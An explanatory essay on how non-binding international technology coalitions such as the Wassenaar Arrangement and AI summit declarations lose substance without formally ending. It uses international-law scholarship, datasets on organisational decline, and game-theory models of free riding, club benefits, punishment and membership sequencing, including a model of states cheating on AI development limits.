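# How non-binding technology coalitions weaken, and how to keep them together

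## What a non-binding coalition is, and how it weakens without ending

Governments make many of their political commitments to one another in non-binding agreements, which are texts that create no legal duty. Examples are a joint declaration at the end of a summit, or a common list of goods that each state will license before export. No state ratifies the agreement, and any government can drop its commitment without breaking international law. The states that have signed or joined the agreement form a coalition. Much of the international governance of technology now rests on such coalitions. They include the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which some forty states coordinate their export controls (national rules that require a licence to send listed goods or technology abroad), the signatories of the AI summit declarations since 2023, and Pax Silica, a US-led coalition on the supply chains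 behind computer chips and AI.

These coalitions usually weaken as members do less and less of what they agreed to do, even though they stay on the list and keep sending delegates. Members seldom walk out, so the weakening is hard to spot from outside, and sometimes from inside.

### Why states choose not to sign a treaty

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law. A state that joins a treaty must observe its terms. If it breaks them, it is legally responsible, and the injured party can demand reparations or take countermeasures. A non-binding agreement has none of these legal consequences, according to *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, 2023).

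A non-binding agreement can be hard to tell from a binding one by its text. Some non-binding agreements have numbered articles, a date of entry into force and even a clause on disputes. Governments sometimes disagree about whether an agreement is binding. The United States regarded the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as non-binding, while Iran insisted that it was binding. Drafters mostly signal their intention through their choice of verbs. An official at the US Federal Trade Commission told Bradley and colleagues that State Department lawyers clear the agency's drafts by email, perhaps with a request to change "shall" to "intend to".

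Lipson (1991), in *Why are some international agreements informal?*, gave what is still the standard explanation of why governments choose informal agreements over treaties. By long convention, a state that signs a treaty stakes its reputation on keeping it, which makes its promise more credible. An informal agreement has a more ambiguous status, and governments use it for that reason. It lets them avoid a visible national pledge, skip ratification, settle a matter quickly and quietly, and change or abandon the bargain later. Informal agreements can also settle serious matters. In Lipson's example, the two superpowers used one to end the Cuban missile crisis.

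American officials most readily mention ratification as an obstacle to binding agreements. Under the US Constitution, a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. Bradley and colleagues report that the Clinton administration sent the Senate about twenty-three treaties a year and the Obama administration about five. When a congressional committee asked Secretary of State John Kerry why the Iran deal was not a treaty, he answered that "you can't pass a treaty anymore". Partner countries have obstacles too. A Colombian agency needs approval from the country's highest authority before it can bind the state, so the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission signs non-binding arrangements with it instead.

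Secrecy is another attraction of non-binding agreements. Until a new US law took effect in September 2023, the executive branch had no general duty to publish these agreements or report them to Congress, and the new law covers only some of them. To build a database of just over 3,000, Bradley and colleagues had to send freedom-of-information requests to more than twenty federal agencies and sue three departments.

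Non-binding agreements are also easier to revise. An official at the US Environmental Protection Agency said the agency prefers non-binding texts because, if it loses its funding, nothing obliges it to carry on. Hathaway, in *Nonbinding International Agreements*, a set of slides for the Council of Europe, adds that the non-binding form may be better suited to fields where technology changes quickly. For chips and AI, ease of revision is probably the strongest of the reasons. A performance threshold that identifies the most advanced chips this year may identify ordinary ones a few years later, and a treaty amendment that must pass dozens of legislatures will not keep up.

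States also have a motive for choosing informal agreements that officials discuss less. The legal scholar Jacob Cogan, quoted in Koremenos (2011), says these agreements shift authority to match differences in power "when those differences cannot be acknowledged formally". Few parliaments would ratify a text giving another country the last word, but an informal understanding to the same effect needs no vote. It also leaves the smaller members with nothing to cite when the powerful one oversteps.

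This flexibility makes commitments less credible. No court will enforce a non-binding agreement, the international rules on withdrawal do not apply, and governments tend to think they lose less by leaving one than by leaving a binding agreement. Negotiators know this, and in talks on a US–Russian weapons reduction agreement in the early 2000s, George W. Bush proposed a non-binding text while Vladimir Putin held out for a legally binding one, partly to secure the American commitment.

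### How much the legal form matters

The distinction between binding and non-binding agreements arguably gets too much attention. Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, describe "hard" law as having precise obligations, being legally binding, and delegating some authority to a third party. Soft law is weaker in one or more of these respects. On this view, legal status is only one of several ways in which agreements differ. A treaty can be so vague that no conduct would clearly breach it, while a non-binding text can list exact thresholds, require burdensome action and set up a procedure for checking on members.

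The sceptic then points out that international law has no police. States keep their treaties out of self-interest, because they expect others to reciprocate, because they care about their reputation, or because they fear informal punishment, and all of these motives can work for a declaration too. If that is right, whether an agreement changes anything depends instead on its depth, meaning how far members have to change what they would otherwise do, and on monitoring, meaning whether anyone can tell if they have done it. Raustiala (2010), in *Information and International Agreements*, observes that a lack of information about performance is often a major barrier to cooperation. The nearly two hundred agreements in his dataset are all treaties, but they differ in how they provide for that information, so a binding form does not by itself ensure that members know what the others are doing.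 It does not guarantee a penalty either. In *What's left out and why?*, Koremenos looks for formal agreements that lack a punishment clause even though the problem they address calls for one.

Bradley and colleagues accept a lot of this. They write that non-binding agreements often work much as binding ones do, and they cite the philosopher Andrei Marmor's point that the form makes no practical difference where the parties only need to coordinate. But they find binding agreements harder to abandon. An open debate and vote in a legislature show partners how broad the support for an agreement is, which a minister's signature does not, and breaking a legal promise may do more harm to a state's reputation. Guzman, who writes on the design of international agreements, argues that choosing soft law, omitting monitoring and omitting dispute settlement each make a commitment less credible. He finds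 it puzzling that states do this, since promises between them are already hard to enforce.

The evidence does not settle whether treaties improve compliance, partly because states do not choose between binding and non-binding agreements at random. A government that badly wants its partner to perform asks for a treaty, so better compliance with treaties might reflect how much the parties cared in the first place. The question also matters less to anyone designing a technology coalition, because domestic politics will usually have ruled out a treaty before drafting starts, as it did for the Obama administration with the Iran nuclear deal and the emissions targets in the Paris Agreement on climate change. Designers can still choose how deep the commitments go and how to monitor them, but they need another way to provide what a treaty would have, above all an early, hard-to-fake sign that each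 member is committed.

### Cohesion, dilution and collapse

Cohesion is the degree to which members keep doing together what they said they would do. A coalition with sixty signatories can therefore be less cohesive than one with six.

Collapse is the sudden end of a coalition, either because its members dissolve it or because members it cannot do without leave. *Are international organisations in decline?* (Debre and Dijkstra, 2023) uses the Warsaw Pact, which collapsed after the Cold War, as its example of an organisation that met a "sudden death" with no stage of decline beforehand. In dilution, the coalition formally continues but gradually loses its content, its members' effort or their shared purpose.

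The closest concept to dilution in the academic literature is what Debre and Dijkstra call decline. They start from the dictionary definition, a "gradual and continuous loss of strength, numbers, quality or value", and conclude that the process must be continuous and have a clear downward trend. The definition is useful mainly because it excludes a single bad summit or a long deadlock in which nothing gets worse.

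Debre and Dijkstra also separate absolute from relative decline. An organisation declines absolutely when it loses members, staff, authority or output. It declines relatively when states come to treat it as less central to their dealings with one another. The two can move in opposite directions, and apparently they have. On the absolute measures, Debre and Dijkstra find growth or standstill almost everywhere. Of the 534 organisations in their main dataset, only 23 ended up with fewer members than they had at their founding. To measure relative decline, they counted how often speakers at the annual General Debate of the United Nations mentioned any of 34 major organisations between 1970 and 2018. Mentions peaked in 1996 and have since fallen below the level of the 1980s. This is a rough proxy, since it counts denunciation the same as praise. Still, the gap between the two measures is a good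 reason to distrust a membership list as a sign of health.

Dilution is broader than decline in this sense, because a coalition with no staff or budget can still lose most of its substance. It happens in five main ways, and a coalition can experience several at once.

- The texts get weaker. One verb can be enough: the drafters of the Paris Agreement wrote that states "should" meet the provision on emissions targets, where "shall" would have made it a legal duty. In that case the softening came before anyone signed, but in a series of declarations it can come a year or two later, between one text and the next.
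- The membership widens and has less in common. The World Trade Organization has gained members while its standing has fallen since the breakdown of the Doha Round of global trade talks, though Debre and Dijkstra do not say that the growth caused the fall.
- Members do not keep their commitments. Central American governments have run their economic integration scheme under three successive names, and Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, lists it among those whose members meet regularly and leave their trade barriers in place.
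- The leading state obtains a carve-out, an exemption from a rule that others still have to keep. In 2021 the OECD and the G20 reached a non-binding agreement on global tax reform, including a minimum tax on large companies; in June 2025 the G7 announced an understanding that would exclude groups with a US parent from its main enforcement rules.
- The meetings no longer decide anything. A European conference on technical standards for railways, founded in 1882, survived the First World War on paper and even took in new members, but France and Germany had deadlocked it from 1914, and it dissolved in 1938.

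Some of these changes are much easier to see than others. Anyone can compare two declarations, and new members are usually announced in a press release. But when a ministry quietly stops working on a commitment, it leaves no public trace unless someone has the job of asking.

### How often international bodies fade

Most research on this question concerns formal intergovernmental organisations with a headquarters and paid staff. Two notable datasets measure different things.

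Gray studied how many organisations that exist on paper do any work. She coded seventy economic organisations that aim at free trade among their members, year by year from 1948 to 2013, on whether they were active and whether their members traded as much as expected. She took the data on activity from the *Yearbook of International Organizations* and checked it against a news digest.

For the expected figure she used a gravity model, the standard tool for the purpose in trade economics. It predicts the trade between two countries from the size of their economies, the distance between their capitals, and whether they share a language, a border or a colonial past. Gray added up the results for all pairs of members and subtracted predicted trade from actual trade:

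residual = actual trade − predicted trade

An organisation counted as alive if it met at least once in the year and had a residual of zero or more, and as a "zombie" if it showed some activity but had a negative residual. It counted as dead if the yearbook did not list it or listed it as inactive, regardless of how much its members traded. About 52 percent of organisations were alive, nearly 38 percent were zombies and about 10 percent were dead.

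Gray acknowledges that the measure is blunt. Countries belong to several trade agreements at once, so a high residual may have nothing to do with the organisation being scored. The measure can also underrate an organisation. The Economic Community of West African States made little progress on trade, but from 1990 it turned to security and built a peacekeeping system that many regard as the best in Africa. A score based on trade misses that, so Gray dealt with such changes of mission separately in her statistical checks. Her scores do agree well with three earlier ratings of economic organisations by other researchers (Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency that normally runs from 0 to 1, was 0.83).

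A zombie organization can also recover under this coding. The Arab Maghreb Union, a North African bloc, became a zombie in 1994, when its heads of state stopped meeting, and recovered in 2013, after the Arab Spring.

A 2020 study by the political scientist Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni covers 561 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1815 and 2005, each with at least three member states, a permanent secretariat, and regular meetings and budgets. By 2015, 218 of them, or 39 percent, had ended. Members dissolved 58 outright, 61 gave way to a successor with a substantially different mandate or membership, 40 merged into another body, and only four ended because their founding treaty had an expiry date. The 48 that fell silent, 22 percent of those that ended, are the most relevant here. She counted an organisation in this group once it had shown no activity for more than ten years, even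 if it still existed on paper.

The organisations that ended had lasted 23 years on average, and about half of them ended within two decades of their founding. The average excludes organisations that still exist, so it understates how long a typical one lasts. Organisations with many members, those with global reach, and technical and scientific bodies were less likely to end. Security organisations had the highest risk of ending, but that result was statistically significant only when the analysis excluded organisations that had merged or handed their work on to a successor.

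Gray's 10 percent and Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's 39 percent are compatible because they measure different things. Gray's shares cover all the years in her data, so an organisation that worked for thirty years and then died adds thirty living years and only a few dead ones. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni records the final fate of each organisation over two centuries. She has no zombie category because, she says, rating the vitality of every organisation since 1815 would be close to impossible, so her 343 survivors include both active and comatose organisations. She finds that a large and varied membership seems to help an organisation last, but an organisation that lasts may still do very little.

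These numbers apply only partly to coalitions without a treaty, first because neither dataset contains any. Both include only organisations with a secretariat and regular meetings. Gray says that agreements which exist only on paper would need different criteria, because they cost nothing to run. A formal organisation that has lost its purpose still needs dues, premises and staff, and eventually a finance ministry objects to the expense. A declaration needs none of these and can stay in force for decades after officials have stopped reading it. A coalition without a founding treaty can also end without any formal act. Informal coalitions therefore probably have fewer recorded deaths than formal organisations and a larger share of zombies, but nobody has counted.

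The measures also fit technology coalitions poorly. Actual trade can be compared with a predicted level, but there is no similar benchmark for a pledge to develop AI responsibly or a promise to consult before changing a control list. The ten-year test is also of little use for the AI summits, which began only in 2023.

Gray's explanation of why some organisations stay alive is the part of her work that applies least to technology coalitions. She finds that organisations are more likely to stay alive when their secretariat has real autonomy and sits in a city where capable people want to live, which she measures by the hardship allowance the US State Department pays its own staff there. Most technology coalitions have little or no secretariat. Officials in national ministries do the work alongside their other jobs, and will spend time on it for as long as their own government sees a reason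 to.

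## Working out what each member gains by contributing

A government keeps officials working on a non-binding agreement for as long as it would lose something by stopping, and usually it would lose very little. It seldom needs to leave, because a state that stays and does less saves as much money as one that leaves, and it keeps its seat, its access to whatever the others share, and its name on the communiqué. Leaving is also public, so partners resent it and journalists ask about it. A state that wants to end its duties under a treaty has to give notice and withdraw, as the economist Barrett notes in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*. The signatory of a declaration has no such reason to leave, because the declaration imposes no binding duties.

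Free riding means enjoying a shared benefit without contributing to it. A small made-up example is enough to work out how far free riding will go in a coalition and what would stop it.

### Ten states with one shared task

Suppose ten states agree to license exports of a certain machine, so that it does not reach a hostile army. Doing the job properly costs a state 5, in lost sales and officials' time. Each state that does it makes all ten states safer, by an amount worth 2 to each of them, itself included. The unit could be anything, say millions of dollars a year. If n states contribute:

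a contributor nets 2n − 5

a state that does not contribute gets 2n

If all ten members contribute, each gains 20 and pays 5, for a net gain of 15, and the coalition gains 150 in total. Suppose one government then quietly lets its licensing office run down. The nine remaining contributions are worth 18 to every state. The state that stopped contributing pays nothing, so it nets 18, while the other nine net 13 each. Each of those nine has lost only 2, which is easy to miss, but the ten together are 15 worse off.

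| States contributing | Each contributor nets | Each other state gets | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | – | 150 |
| 9 | 13 | 18 | 135 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 | 60 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 | 45 |
| 2 | −1 | 4 | 30 |
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |

A state that stops contributing saves 5 and loses the 2 it would have got from its own effort, so it ends up 3 ahead whatever the other nine do. Each of the others can make the same calculation. If a state instead cuts its effort by half, it gains 1.5 and each of the others loses 1, which is even harder to detect.

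### Where the shirking ends

If each state looked only at its own 3, all ten would stop and end up with nothing. A large enough group can do better by acting together. In *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, Schelling (1973) studied choices where each person's result depends on how many others choose the same way. He defined k as the size of the smallest group whose members all gain by contributing together, even if nobody else contributes. In the ten-state example k is three, because three contributors would gain 1 each while two would lose 1 each. Schelling adds that the group's members may well resent the free riders, who do better than they do.

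*Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) starts from the fact that no third party can enforce an agreement between states. The agreement therefore has to be self-enforcing, which means each member must prefer to stay, given how the others would respond if it left. Carlo Carraro and Domenico Siniscalco set out the test in a 1993 paper, reprinted in FEEM's *Coalitions and Networks*. A coalition is profitable if its members do better than they would with no cooperation, and it is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

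In the example, a coalition of four contributors is profitable, since each nets 3. But one of them will stop, because the other three would still find it worthwhile to continue and it would then get 6. If one of three contributors stopped, the other two would each contribute 5 and get back only 4, so they would stop as well. The first would then get 0 instead of 1, so it keeps contributing. None of the other seven states wants to join the three, because its net gain would fall from 6 to 3.

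The total gain has by now fallen from 150 to 45, although all ten states are still signatories. The first state to cut back its contribution expected its own gain to rise from 15 to 18, but it ends up with 6.

Even the group of three depends on monitoring. Each member keeps contributing because it knows that the other two would notice if it stopped, and would stop too. If they didn't notice and kept contributing, the member that stopped would get 4 instead of 1. The model also doesn't show which three states would contribute, since every state would rather be one of the other seven. The FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, raises this objection in a chapter explaining Barrett's theory, and suggests that differences between countries would help determine which ones contribute.

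The same chapter works through Barrett's own example, also with ten countries. Members decide together how much each will do, and they ask more of one another as the group grows. The stable number is again three. Total gains are 38,000 with no agreement, 57,200 with the stable one and 200,000 if everyone cooperates, so the stable agreement achieves about 12 percent of the possible increase. The temptation to leave also grows with membership. A country gains 600 by leaving a group of four but 12,600 by leaving a group of ten, because it avoids a much larger contribution.

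Most later work on climate agreements has reached similar results. Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, calls this the "small coalition paradox" and finds that, without penalties on outsiders, stable groups have two or three members however many countries there are. Ten identical countries would form five pairs, and their average carbon price would be a fifth of the efficient price.

There is an exception in which every member contributes but the coalition gains little, so a long list of members is not necessarily reassuring. Suppose the cost of contributing is 19 instead of 5. If all ten contribute, each nets 1. If one stopped, the others would gain only 18 each for a cost of 19, so they would stop too. That prospect keeps all ten contributing, for a total net gain of 10. When the cost was 5, the coalition achieved 45 of a possible 150. Barrett found the same pattern in his models, where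 large agreements hold together when cooperation adds little to what countries would get anyway and fail when it would add a lot.

Full membership can therefore hide free riding. Barrett argues that when countries negotiate a treaty by consensus, every state with a stake may join and comply, and the free riding takes the form of obligations that are too weak. This creates the trade-off between how many members a coalition has and how much it requires of them.

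### Paying the others to contribute

If a fourth state joined the three still contributing, each of the three would gain 2, or 6 in all. The newcomer would need only a little over 3 to make up for its loss, so the three could afford to pay it to join. Carraro and Siniscalco show that this does not work if no state can commit to staying in. Even without the payment, each of the original three would be better off outside a group of four, and leaving would also save it its share of the payment.

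Their next result is more hopeful. If the original members can somehow bind themselves, they can use part of their own gains to pay others to join, and in the ten-state example they can bring in everyone. Three committed states pay each of the other seven slightly more than 3 a year for as long as it contributes, which costs each of the three about 7. With all ten contributing, each of the three nets about 8, up from 1, and each of the seven gets just over 18, up from 6.

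This is a large return on the commitment of three states out of ten, but a non-binding agreement doesn't commit them. Each of the three could save 10 a year by dropping both its own contribution and its payments. Nordhaus also warns that payments will lead states to keep renegotiating who gets how much, since any division is unstable if a majority can change it. In his illustration, three regions share a gain of 300 equally until two of them propose to take 110 each and leave the third with 80.

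### Club benefits

A club benefit is a gain available only to members, such as access to a market or to scarce chips. Nordhaus lists four conditions for a successful club: members share something worth having, each is better off after paying its dues, they can shut out or penalise outsiders at low cost to themselves, and none wants to leave.

In the ten-state example, a state gains 3 by stopping its contributions, so a club benefit that goes only to contributors has to be worth more than 3. Suppose it is worth 4. If all ten states contribute, each nets 19. A state that stops loses the benefit and nets 18, so it is better off by 1 if it contributes.

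That assumes the others always find out. Suppose instead that they catch a shirker, and actually withdraw the benefit, with probability p. A state that stops can then expect:

18 + 4 × (1 − p)

This is less than 19 only if p is greater than ¾. The coalition has to catch and penalise shirking more than three times in four, which is difficult for a few officials reading one another's annual reports. In general, p has to be greater than 3 divided by the value of the benefit, so if the benefit is worth 12, p only has to be greater than ¼. A coalition that is bad at monitoring can partly make up for it by offering a more valuable benefit that it can withdraw.

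If every signatory gets the benefit, the incentive to contribute doesn't change. A contributor now nets 19 and a shirker gets 22, so the difference is still 3. The benefit may well bring in more signatories, because a state now gets 4 for signing, but it gives them no more reason to do the work. This is probably the easiest mistake to make in designing a coalition, since governments like to announce the benefits of membership on the day the members sign.

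Nordhaus's own model leaves this problem out. In the club he proposes, a country counts as a member only if it keeps a minimum price on carbon emissions, so every member contributes. Members put a uniform tariff on imports from all other countries. Nordhaus divided the world into 15 regions and ran 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff. With no tariff, no region joined. In one case, where the price is $25 a tonne and the other high-income countries are already members, the United States is better off staying out by $8.2 billion a year if there is no tariff, but better off joining by $44.1 billion a year if the tariff is 4 percent.

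Part of the reason is that a small tariff brings in money for the countries that impose it, so they have no reason not to use it. Nordhaus also assumes that outsiders do not retaliate. Both assumptions are doubtful for a technology coalition, because a state that withholds chips from a partner loses the sale, and the partner may retaliate by withholding something the state needs. The tariff also does not work for every target carbon price. With a target of $100 a tonne, even a 10 percent tariff does not bring in every region, and mid-range tariffs lead to a lower average world carbon price than a $50 target would, because many countries prefer to pay the penalty.

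### What repeated dealings and reputation add

So far each state has chosen only once, but members of a real coalition meet every year and can respond to what the others did the year before. The simplest response is what game theorists call a grim strategy, in which each member contributes as long as all the others do and stops for good if any of them stops.

According to the FAO chapter, this works only if states give enough weight to next year's gains compared with this year's. That weight, the discount factor, must be at least the one-off gain from cheating divided by the difference between what the cheat gets that year and what it gets each year after cooperation ends. In the ten-state example, the minimum is (18 − 15) / (18 − 0), or one-sixth, so any government that values next year's gains at least a sixth as much as this year's should keep contributing. Taken at face value, this result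 means free riding would hardly be a problem.

Nobody would carry out the threat, however. Once one state has stopped contributing, the other nine still net 13 each. To punish it, they would have to give up all 13, every year, over a shortfall that reduces each one's gain by 2. They would much rather talk to the shirker and start again. The shirker knows this, so it has little to fear. Nordhaus compares such punishments to a doomsday device and finds them least attractive against a state whose contribution was small.

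Carraro and Siniscalco give further reasons why threats to retaliate are unconvincing. Cutting pollution takes investment that a country cannot easily undo, so it will not switch its effort off and on to punish a neighbour. A country that pollutes more in retaliation also harms itself and cannot limit the harm to the offender. Likewise, a ministry that has spent two years getting an export licensing rule through parliament will not repeal it because a partner has fallen behind, and repealing it would let the machines reach the hostile army the rule was meant to keep them from.

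Barrett therefore looked for agreements that survive renegotiation, meaning that the punishers would be willing to carry out the punishment when the time came. In the example, suppose a shirker must make amends by contributing alone for a year while the other contributors take the year off. Each of the others then gets 2. In a group of three they normally net 1, so they would carry out the punishment. In a group of four they normally net 3, so they would rather forgive the shirker. The limit is three again, but it varies a great deal with the problem. Barrett (1999), in *A Theory of Full International Cooperation*, finds that some problems allow cooperation among 200 countries, while for others even three are too many.

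A lighter punishment works better. Suppose only two of the ten members stop contributing for a year while the shirker resumes. Eight states are then contributing, so the two get 16 each instead of their usual 15 and have good reason to insist on the punishment. The shirker gets 11 that year, so it loses 4 after gaining 3 by shirking. On paper, this keeps all ten contributing if they value next year's gains at least three-quarters as much as this year's. But it also leaves seven blameless members with 11 instead of 15, and outsiders could easily mistake the two members on authorised leave for shirkers. Governments seem unlikely to agree to it in that form. Still, the arithmetic favours a small penalty that is fixed in advance and benefits the members who impose it.

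Reputation can also give members a reason to contribute. Barrett notes that a state known for breaking its word may find it harder to enter later agreements, and that states unaffected by the breach may still penalise it to keep the habit from spreading. In the example, a good reputation works like a club benefit. It has to be worth more than 3 a year, and the state must stand a real chance of losing it. Others must therefore be able to see a shortfall and agree that it is one, which is difficult when members have only written that they "intend to" do something. States mostly comply with the treaties they sign, but Barrett mentions that they may only sign up to what they would have done anyway, in which case their compliance is little evidence of how strong reputation is.

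### A model of cheating on AI agreements

Aarne and Petrie (2025) apply this kind of reasoning to AI in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. They propose fitting AI chips with a tamper-resistant processor that can prove to a foreign government what the chip has been doing, and they ask whether an agreement that relies on such chips would last.

Their model has two rival powers or blocs. Each can keep to the agreed limits on AI development or secretly break them to get ahead. Once one side detects a breach it abandons the limits too, and an unrestricted race begins. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each side. Winning the race is worth W, and losing it is worth 0, the same as a catastrophe that harms both. If D is the probability that the race ends in catastrophe, and V is the probability that the side that cheated first wins, given that there is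 no catastrophe, then the agreement is stable when:

W × (1 − D) × V < 1

Aarne and Petrie take W to be at most 1.5, a compromise between two views of what states want. If states value extra territory and resources in proportion to the amount, W would be between 2 and 10. If they care little about gains beyond what they already hold, it would be close to 1. Aarne and Petrie put D at 10 percent or more, partly because the median machine-learning researcher in a 2023 survey saw at least a 5 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. With W at 1.5 and D at 10 percent, cheating is worthwhile only if the first to cheat has more than a 74 percent chance of winning. They think quick detection would keep that chance much nearer to 50 percent.

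The result is sensitive to W, as they acknowledge. If winning is worth 2, the threshold falls to about 56 percent, which leaves very little room. They also appear to be mistaken in writing that cheating is never worthwhile once D is greater than 1/W, since their own inequality gives 1 − 1/W. If winning is worth 3, a one-third risk of catastrophe is enough to keep both sides honest under the published rule, but the correct figure is two-thirds.

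The larger difficulty in applying Aarne and Petrie's model to a coalition of partners is its assumption that any detected breach ends the agreement, which is the grim strategy again. That threat is more believable between two rivals than among ten states. Barrett finds that the possibility of renegotiation undermines such threats only when there are three or more players, and a rival that is racing ahead does far more damage than a partner that falls a little behind. A member that shirks in the ten-state example is only saving a bit of money, not trying to win anything. But the assumption limits the model to explaining collapse. Aarne and Petrie concede that real conduct would range from refusing a single inspection to training a forbidden model in a secret data centre, and that stability may depend on how states handle the cases in between. Dilution consists almost entirely of such cases.

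### Unequal states

No ministry could put figures like 5 and 2 on a real licensing system, so the example is useful mainly for showing which quantities matter. It also assumes that each state gives up more by contributing than it gets back from its own effort, which is not true of all technology agreements. Barrett distinguishes coordination problems, in which every party wants to do what the others are doing. A shared format for exchanging test results may be one of these. Once most members have adopted the format, a member gains nothing by shirking, and the designer can leave out most of the mechanisms described above.

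The most damaging assumption is that all ten states are alike. Schelling acknowledges that in his model only the number of contributors matters, not which individuals they are. Real states get very different returns. If one large state gained 6 from each contribution, including its own, it would contribute its 5 whatever the others did, and the smaller members could rely on that. Nordhaus similarly finds that a country acting alone on climate policy does more the larger its share of the world economy. His regions also respond very differently to the same club. Canada joins in 88 percent of the cases that include a tariff, India in 53 percent and South Africa in 45 percent, largely because some economies depend much more heavily than others on carbon or on trade. A designer therefore has to calculate the gain separately for each state invited, because the result for the most eager one doesn't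 predict the results for the others.

The gain from contributing also depends on outsiders. Schelling remarks that in whaling, the number of ships that respect a quota probably matters less than the number that do not, because enough unrestrained whalers can cancel out any amount of restraint by the others. Export controls can work the same way. If firms in a country outside the coalition sell an equivalent machine, a member's contribution may be worth far less than 2 to anyone, and adding members who do not make the machine will not help.

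The reverse case is a state whose supply nobody else can replace. The Netherlands is close to this position, since the Dutch firm ASML makes the lithography machines used for the most advanced chips. Suppose the other nine members' contributions are worthless without this state's. If it values the shared goal as much as they do, it has no reason to stop contributing, because it would lose 15 where an ordinary member would gain 3. If it does not care about the goal, it loses 5 by contributing, while the other nine would lose 135 between them if it stopped. If any other member stopped, each of its partners would lose only 2. The nine could compensate the indispensable state and still come out ahead, and it knows how much its cooperation is worth to them.

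## Deciding whom to admit, and in what order

Some states have much more reason to contribute than others, so the founders of a coalition must decide whether to invite every relevant state at once or begin with the few most willing. A broad coalition, with many and varied members, makes for a better announcement, and more members can mean more effort. But a text that sixty governments will sign usually contains weaker commitments than one that six will sign. Political scientists disagree about how general this trade-off between breadth and depth of commitment is, and much of the disagreement concerns rules that the founders can choose.

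### Starting with the most willing

Many multilateral organisations begin with far fewer members than they eventually hope to have. *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1998) offers an explanation based on voting. Suppose 31 states are ranked by how deep a commitment they want, from the 1st, which wants the deepest, to the 31st, which wants the shallowest. All of them must keep to one common level, and changing that level takes a two-thirds vote, or 21 states.

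Suppose the level is the one the 15th state prefers. Fourteen states want it deeper and sixteen want it shallower, so neither side has 21 votes. The same is true of any level between the preferences of the 11th and the 21st state. One side has enough votes to move the level only if it is outside that range.

If all 31 states found the agreement together, they will probably settle near the preference of the 16th, the middle state. As states come to want more, the 16th state and the fifteen more ambitious ones may soon be dissatisfied, but they have only 16 votes, and a change takes 21. The agreement stays the same until the 21st state also wants more, and from then on it moves only as fast as that state's preference does.

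To illustrate the size of the effect with made-up numbers, suppose the 1st state wants a level of 31, the 2nd wants 30, and so on down to the 31st, which wants 1. Each year, every state wants one unit more than the year before.

| Founders | When the others join | Level at the start | Level after ten years, with all 31 in |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 31 states | – | 16 | 21 |
| The 21 most willing | Immediately | 21 | 21 |
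| The 21 most willing | After ten years | 21 | 28 |

The 21 most willing states settle on a level of 21, the preference of their middle member, the 11th. If the other ten states then join, they and the ten founders ranked 12th to 21st would like to lower the level, but their 20 votes are one too few. Even so, the head start gives no advantage after ten years, because any increase again has to wait for the 21st state. If the founders instead wait before admitting anyone, they can raise the level with 14 votes, and it reaches 28. The ten latecomers cannot then lower it, because only 17 states in all want less.

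In Downs and colleagues' version, the founders admit each candidate as its preferences move closer to their own, which further protects the level of cooperation. Until then, the states left outside do nothing under the agreement. For a technology coalition, this drawback could outweigh the benefit if one of those states makes a machine that nobody else can supply.

Downs and colleagues tested the idea on the European Union and twenty environmental agreements, and they take both as support for the prediction that large agreements become deeper if they started small than if they started large. The European case fits well at the beginning, when six countries went ahead without neighbours that wanted less integration. But one case and twenty agreements are limited evidence. Founders also choose how many states to invite, so an agreement that starts small may become deep because a few governments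 cared a great deal about the problem, and those governments might have got as far with more members.

### Declarations that nobody votes to amend

Signatories of a declaration rarely vote, and if they revise it at all, they usually do so by consensus, which makes the lag worse. In the illustration, the 31 founders who start at 16 can raise the level after a little more than five years under a two-thirds rule, but under a consensus rule they have to wait more than fifteen years for the 31st state.

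The argument for starting small applies less well to non-binding coalitions. Sequencing works in the model because the voting rule locks in what the founders agreed, so twenty states that want less cannot lower the level. In a non-binding coalition, each of those states can do less without a vote.

Downs and colleagues' argument also concerns states that come to want deeper cooperation. Members of a technology coalition may instead lose interest, after an election or once their firms complain about lost sales. Under a two-thirds rule, a treaty would then stay deeper than most members wish, just as it once stayed shallower, because a smaller majority cannot change it. A declaration gives much less protection against weakening, and none if the members write a new one every year, since a newcomer that wants less can weaken the next text.

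The advice to examine a candidate's preferences before it joins still holds, because admission is often the last point at which members have leverage over it. In the Wassenaar Arrangement, a single member can keep a candidate out, but members have no comparable way to remove a state that has stopped trying to meet its commitments.

### Letting members promise different amounts

Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, argues that the trade-off between admitting more members and asking more of each comes from assuming that all members must adopt the same policy. Suppose three states share a polluted sea, and two are keen to clean it up while the third is reluctant. The reluctant state wants to go on polluting, but it doesn't want the other two to pollute more, so they gain nothing by cutting less to bring it in. If it promises a smaller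 cut than theirs, all three are better off.

In Gilligan's model, one state proposes a treaty that sets a separate limit for each state it invites, and bargaining continues until every invited state accepts. If a member cheats, the others return to their old policies for a time. In his example, four states would each emit 1 unit of pollution without a treaty, and a fifth would emit 2.

| | Proposer | Each of three others | Fifth state | Total |
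|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treaty | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Treaty without the fifth state | 0.47 | 0.33 | 2 | 3.47 |
| Treaty with all five | 0.51 | 0.11 | 1.34 | 2.18 |

The fifth state cuts its pollution by only a third, but admitting it leads three of the others to cut more. Because they benefit from its cut, the treaty now gives them more than enough to make them accept, so the proposer asks them for larger cuts. The proposer itself cuts slightly less.

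Gilligan acknowledges that the unanimity requirement is the weak point. The fifth state would be better off outside, benefiting from the others' cuts without making its own. In the model, it joins only because its refusal would stop the treaty. A declaration goes ahead without the states that refuse, so they can free ride. Gilligan's result is therefore a reason to want the reluctant state in and to offer it easier terms, but it doesn't guarantee that the state will join.

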